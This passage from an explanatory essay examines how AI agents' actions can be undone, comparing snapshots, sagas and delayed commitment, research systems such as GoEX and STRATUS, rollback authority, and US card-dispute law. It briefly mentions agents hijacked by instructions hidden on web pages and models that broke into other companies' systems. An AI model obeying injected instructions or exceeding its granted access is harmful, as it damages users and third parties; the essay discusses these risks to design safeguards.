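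A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. Restoring the snapshot taken before the task brings back the right date but erases the five sign-ups. It has no effect on Ben's booking system, Ana's card account or Cleo's inbox. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent holds from the changes it has made in the world, and restoring only the first can cause further harm. If Ana restores only the agent's memory, the agent loses its record of paying Ben and may pay him again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists such duplicated actions among the most serious recovery failures.

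Snapshots can be incomplete even on one computer. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset files with the version-control program Git but do not reset running programs. A program may then keep using settings that are no longer in its files.

Compensating actions come from database research. A long transaction can keep other users of a database waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga, and letting other transactions run between them. The database then guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution".

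Ana's agent could compensate by working backwards through its steps. It would send Cleo a correction, ask Ben for a refund, cancel the rooms and change the date back. This would keep the five sign-ups, but Ben may charge a cancellation fee, and Cleo may be unable to return her ticket.

With delayed commitment, nothing takes effect until a waiting period ends or Ana approves it. The new date stays a draft, Ben holds the rooms, the card company reserves the $2,000 without paying it out, and the email waits in the outbox. If Ana spots the mistake in time, she can cancel everything before anyone has relied on it.

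| Step | Snapshot | Compensating action | Delayed commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the database | Restores the date but erases later sign-ups | Changes the date back and keeps the sign-ups | Works if Ana checks in time, though other members may have to wait |
| Book the hotel | No effect on Ben's system | Cancels the rooms, perhaps for a fee | Works if Ben agrees to hold the rooms |
| Pay | No effect on the payment | Returns the money if Ben or the card issuer agrees | Works until the money moves |
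| Send the email | No effect on Cleo's inbox | Corrects the date but does not refund Cleo's ticket | Works until the email leaves |

Delay is the only technique that helps much with the email, but it has drawbacks. Ben may refuse to hold rooms on a busy weekend, and some steps need the real result of an earlier one, such as a booking number to put in the email. Ana can avoid part of the problem by having the agent send the email last, after she has checked the booking.

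### GoEX

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for undoing the actions of language-model agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check code before it runs, so an agent could act first if the user could undo the action. For actions that can't be undone, they proposed "damage confinement", which limits what the agent can reach. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the agent away from a bank account.

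GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. In one, the language model writes a reverse command, and GoEX tests it on a small mock-up of the database. This lets other users keep working, but the command may be wrong. In the other, GoEX holds the database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects it. This is more reliable but slows other users down, which is the problem that sagas were meant to solve.

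For outside services, GoEX keeps a list of actions and their reversals, and records whether each reversal worked. A developer can fill in the list beforehand. Otherwise the model generates the reversals, and Patil and colleagues accept that it may be wrong once for each type of action. Accepting one such error is reasonable for a chat message but less so for a $2,000 payment.

GoEX's method of limiting damage was also crude, since it decided which login details to give the agent by checking whether the user's request contained the name of the service. Patil and colleagues acknowledged that a sent email cannot really be reversed, but they gave deleting a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, as an example of undo, even though deletion does not help if a colleague has already read the message. They presented a design and a prototype but reported no success rates, so their work gives little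 idea of how often the undo would succeed.

### STRATUS

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version of undo on agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. Before each attempted repair, STRATUS records the system's state and gives it a severity score based on alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score has not risen afterwards, the changes stay. If it has risen, for example from 15 to 30, a separate program reverses the commands, starting with the latest, and the score returns to 15.

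This works only if every command has a reversal, so STRATUS rejects any command that lacks one. It can also replace a dangerous command with a safer one, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

STRATUS, using OpenAI's model GPT-4o, solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in a set of tests called AIOpsLab. The best of the other agents that Chen and colleagues tested solved 6 with the same model. In further tests, STRATUS solved only 2 problems when it could not retry, and 3 when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts. Failed repairs seem to have left the system harder to fix, so undoing them helped the agent succeed as well as limiting the damage.

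STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second set, ITBench, but in eight problems it benefited from a quirk of the simulation that made the fault disappear when the agent restarted the affected component. Many real faults would remain after a restart.

Better models have since reduced the advantage. *AOI* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 10 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems (76.9%) in a plain agent without STRATUS's undo. But the success rate does not cover what the agent left behind in the three problems it failed to solve. An owner who cares about the worst case may still prefer an agent that restores the starting state when it fails.

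STRATUS assumes that nobody else changes the system while its agent is working. It can enforce this among its own agents by letting only one make changes at a time. Ana cannot stop the other club members from using their database, and she has no control over Ben or Cleo.

### Newer systems and harder tests

Little research has addressed recovery so far. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works on agents that keep running and retain memory between tasks, and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

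*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies sagas to agents that decide their next step as they go. Software outside the agent logs everything the agent does. If a step fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and as a last resort compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. A developer can specify that cancelling a flight reverses booking one, or leave a language model to work this out.

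In simulated customer service, agents with RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks and 100% of retail tasks, compared with 82% and 90% for similar agents without it. A task also counted as a success if the agent handed it to a human without leaving unwanted effects. According to Perera and colleagues' logs, the agents with RAC fully completed 81% of the airline tasks and 89% of the retail tasks.

In a harder test, an agent had to book flights for three people and cancel the first two bookings when the third was made to fail. RAC did this in two of three runs, but failed all three with a more capable model, GPT-5.4. These are too few runs to show that stronger models are worse at recovery, but a stronger model was clearly not enough to ensure it.

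A worse weakness for a task like Ana's is that RAC assumes a step had no side effects if it finds no compensating action for it. It could therefore treat the email to Cleo as harmless because nothing can unsend it. RAC also reacts mainly to reported errors. None of Ana's steps failed, so RAC would have done nothing unless somebody had written a check for wrong dates.

Sometimes an agent cannot tell whether there is anything to undo. Suppose Ben's system receives the $2,000 but its confirmation never reaches the agent. If the agent tries again, Ana pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting off the confirmation after an action had gone through. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions. They recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the tasks they could complete. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53.3%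 of trials.

An established remedy is to attach a unique label to each request so that the recipient can recognise and ignore a repeat. The agents recovered every time without duplicates when the recipient supported such labels, but only 3 of the 12 test tasks had this support. Ana's protection against paying twice therefore depends heavily on Ben's software. The main study may exaggerate the problem because it used two small open models, though Sah and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models.

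*Cordon* (2026) combines delay with rollback by staging an agent's changes before applying them. In tests on scripted failures, its median rollback time was about 4 milliseconds. Restoring the files with Git took about 11 milliseconds, but it left a median of 73 differences between the files before and after, and none of the 15 runs could resume. Git's incomplete restoration matters much more than the few extra milliseconds. Neither method could have reached Cleo's inbox.

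### Classifying actions in advance

An agent could avoid some of these problems if it knew beforehand which actions it could undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The user or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Ana's database meets the first two conditions if she has a copy, but Cleo's train ticket means the email fails the third.

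Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects are irreversible. They put 333 in the first class. Of the remaining 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, his ratings matched them for 75 of 148 tools. He rated most of the others harder to undo than the drafts did. Careful people could easily disagree about whether a change is irreversible because someone might have read a notification about it.

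Their experiments give firmer evidence that an undo can harm third parties. In eight tests, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the experimenters then restored the original, which erased the later work every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a human to resolve. In another test, a colleague saved a new version of a project in Git after the agent had saved one. The standard command for undoing the last save removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

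*POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS and an earlier saga-based system, SagaLLM, because people can audit their rollbacks only after the agent has acted. POLAR works out a possible reversal before the agent acts and, according to Waghmare and Sufi, rejects actions that are not reversible enough.

Another option is to require the user's approval before any action that the agent could not simply reverse. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to records of 1,209 harmless runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval, about three for every two runs. That may be tolerable for someone who uses an agent once a day, but a company running thousands of agents would need staff to answer the requests, and the staff might soon start approving requests without reading them.

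### Who would hold the power

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes rollbacks as part of the shared systems that agents will need. It uses the term for any way of voiding or undoing an agent's action, including refunds and the removal of messages. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. The operator of a channel through which agents communicate could similarly remove a message that hijacks every agent that reads it.

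Chan and colleagues also suggest that two users could agree to a trade on the condition that an independent third party, perhaps an automatic monitor, will reverse it if one agent has manipulated the other. They treat when to undo a decision as a separate question from how to undo it, which leaves open who should decide.

People disagree widely about what makes a good recovery from harm done by an AI agent. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of plans for repairing such harm. When two people judged the same pair, their agreement scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones.

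Li and colleagues then trained a program on these judgements and used it to choose among an agent's recovery plans in 50 test tasks. The results were rated 120 points higher than the ordinary agent's on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means people would prefer them about two-thirds of the time. An agent can therefore learn to propose better repairs, but it learns what people prefer on average. If Ana wants the cheapest solution and Cleo wants her ticket refunded, somebody still has to decide which repair to make.

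The table compares five parties that could hold the power to undo an agent's actions. "Operator" means the company that runs the agent for its customers, and "platform" means a bank, marketplace or hosting company through which the agent acts.

| Holder | What it can usually reverse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | Changes to their own files and accounts | May claim an error to escape a bad bargain |
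| Operator | Changes that it has logged and kept copies of | May deny an error to avoid paying for it |
| Model developer | Very little, though it can correct or withdraw the model | Rarely has access to the affected systems |
| Platform | Transactions in its own records | May favour whichever side brings it more business |
| Court | Whatever it can order one of the others to reverse | Acts slowly and needs someone it can reach |

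Ana can correct her own calendar without anyone's permission, but she should not be able to take $2,000 out of Ben's account whenever she says her agent made a mistake. The operator has better evidence because it holds the log, but it may have to compensate her if the log shows a fault. Quoine had a similar conflict of interest when it reversed trades that its own error had caused.

Model developers are poorly placed to undo an agent's actions. When its models broke into other companies' systems, Anthropic could do little more than notify the victims and help them. A developer with standing access to every customer's accounts could repair more, but one stolen password would then put all those accounts at risk.

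For payments and bookings, the platform is usually the fastest option and can hear from both sides, but it has to bear some of the cost. Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist because they cannot predict demand if customers' agents keep cancelling orders. They think governments may have to intervene where the benefits outweigh this problem. Courts are more independent but can take years to rule, while a hotel may need to know within days whether its rooms are free.

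### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Many systems used in hiring, education and lending count as high-risk. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

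An agent that books hotels would normally fall outside Article 14. Where the article does apply, it concerns how companies design a system and does not give the overseer power over other people. Suppose an employer's system wrongly rejects Ana's job application and the employer hires Ben. A manager can reverse the rejection, but Ben still has a contract. The employer may have to offer Ana a different job or pay her compensation. Article 14 does not specify which, or when an overseer *must* reverse an output.

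The article is still useful because a manager who cannot override the system could not correct the rejection before the employer hires Ben. It quickly becomes less useful once somebody has relied on the result.

### Card disputes and unauthorised transfers

Chan and colleagues cite US law on disputed card payments as an example of a government requiring businesses to accept reversals. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a consumer has 60 days from the first statement showing an error to dispute it in writing. Errors include unauthorised charges and charges for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

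Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also have their own procedure, called a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank. The seller can contest this with evidence. A chargeback is a compensating action, since the original payment stays on the record. It works well against a hotel that takes Ana's money and turns her away. But Ben offered exactly the rooms that her agent ordered, so he would have good grounds to contest a chargeback.

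Ana might argue instead that she never authorised the payment. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But a use is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Ana had given the agent her card to book a hotel, and Ben had no way of knowing which weekend she meant.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also protects consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. If a thief takes Ana's debit card and she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, she loses at most $50. If she reports it later, she may lose up to $500. If she does not report a problem within 60 days of receiving her statement, there is no limit on what she may lose from transfers made after that.

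A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. If Ana lends her card to a friend for a $50 purchase and the friend spends $500, she bears the loss. An AI agent is not legally a person, so a bank could argue either that Ana made the payment herself with a tool or that she had given the agent access. She would probably have to pay for the wrong weekend under either argument.

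Ana's position is better if a criminal hijacks the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. Under the official interpretation of the US rules, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. Ana could argue that this happened, but the bank could reply that the criminal never obtained her card details and only misled a tool she had chosen. The drafters of the 1978 statute did not have this case in mind.

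Ana can still challenge the booking itself. Under ordinary contract law, or the UN model law in a country that has enacted it, she may get out of the contract if Ben should have noticed the mistake. She would have a much better chance if she had told him the correct weekend in an earlier message.

### Payment schemes for agents

Payment companies are trying to make such disputes easier to settle by recording what the user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the user is present, they sign a mandate for the exact purchase. If the agent will buy something on its own, the user signs instructions beforehand, which can include a description of the item and a maximum price.

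If Ana had signed an instruction to book the second weekend in July for up to $2,000 and the agent had booked a weekend in June, the mandate would show that the agent went beyond her instructions. Ben could hardly claim to be surprised if his system had received it. But if Ana had signed the final booking without noticing the date, her signature would be strong evidence against her. In either case, the mandate is only evidence, and the card network's rules and the law still determine who pays.

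Visa and Mastercard have introduced substitute card numbers that work only for a particular agent and within limits set by the user. This is an example of what GoEX calls damage confinement. A limit of $2,000 would not have prevented Ana's mistake, but it would have stopped her agent from paying twice.

Other schemes give the customer less protection than an ordinary card. x402, a protocol developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets agents pay websites in stablecoins. No card issuer is involved to carry out a chargeback, so the customer gets the money back only if the seller sends it in a new payment. The trading companies that Finder examined also leave the risk with the customer, so protection tends to be weakest where an agent can lose money fastest.

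### False claims of agent error

Chan and colleagues list the abuse of rollbacks as an open question. Most obviously, a user could blame the agent for a decision they now regret. If Ana books Ben's hotel for $2,000 and then finds another for $1,600, she could save $400 by falsely claiming that the agent made an error.

The temptation to allege an error is greater when prices move. Suppose Ana's agent buys 100 shares at $40, and a week later they are equally likely to be worth $50 or $30 each. If she can return them at cost by alleging an error, she gains $1,000 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls. Being able to do this is worth $500 to her on average, and whoever has to take the shares back bears that cost.

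A short deadline removes most of that value. If the price can move by only 20 cents either way before the deadline, the same right is worth about $10, and a $20 fee for a failed complaint would make most false claims pointless. Nasdaq's rules on erroneous trades combine a short deadline with a fee for failed complaints. But an ordinary user may not check what an agent did for days, so a deadline that suits professional traders would also rule out many honest claims.

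The agent's account of a disputed purchase is no more reliable than it was after the accidental deletions, and a user who wants a refund could keep asking until the agent agrees that it made a mistake. A record of the original instruction, made before anyone knew how the purchase would turn out, is much harder to manipulate. It also helps if the user, the operator and the seller each have a copy, because an operator with the only log could hide a real fault.

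Vague instructions will still make an agent's mistakes hard to prove. If Ana asked for "a nice hotel near the hills", nobody can show that Ben's hotel was the wrong one, and a rule that accepted her word would let her cancel almost any booking. A platform could limit refunds to cases where the agent's action contradicts a recorded instruction, or where the seller should have noticed something odd. Some people with real complaints would then get nothing because their instructions were vague.

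Even when claims are honest, easy reversals create moral hazard. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks as insurance, with users paying a premium and bearing part of each loss, and ask whether access could depend on how reliable the agent is. If Ana had to bear the first $200 of any loss, she would have more reason to check the date, and a false claim would save her only $200 instead of $400. But $200 would be a serious loss for a poorer user whose agent had simply failed.
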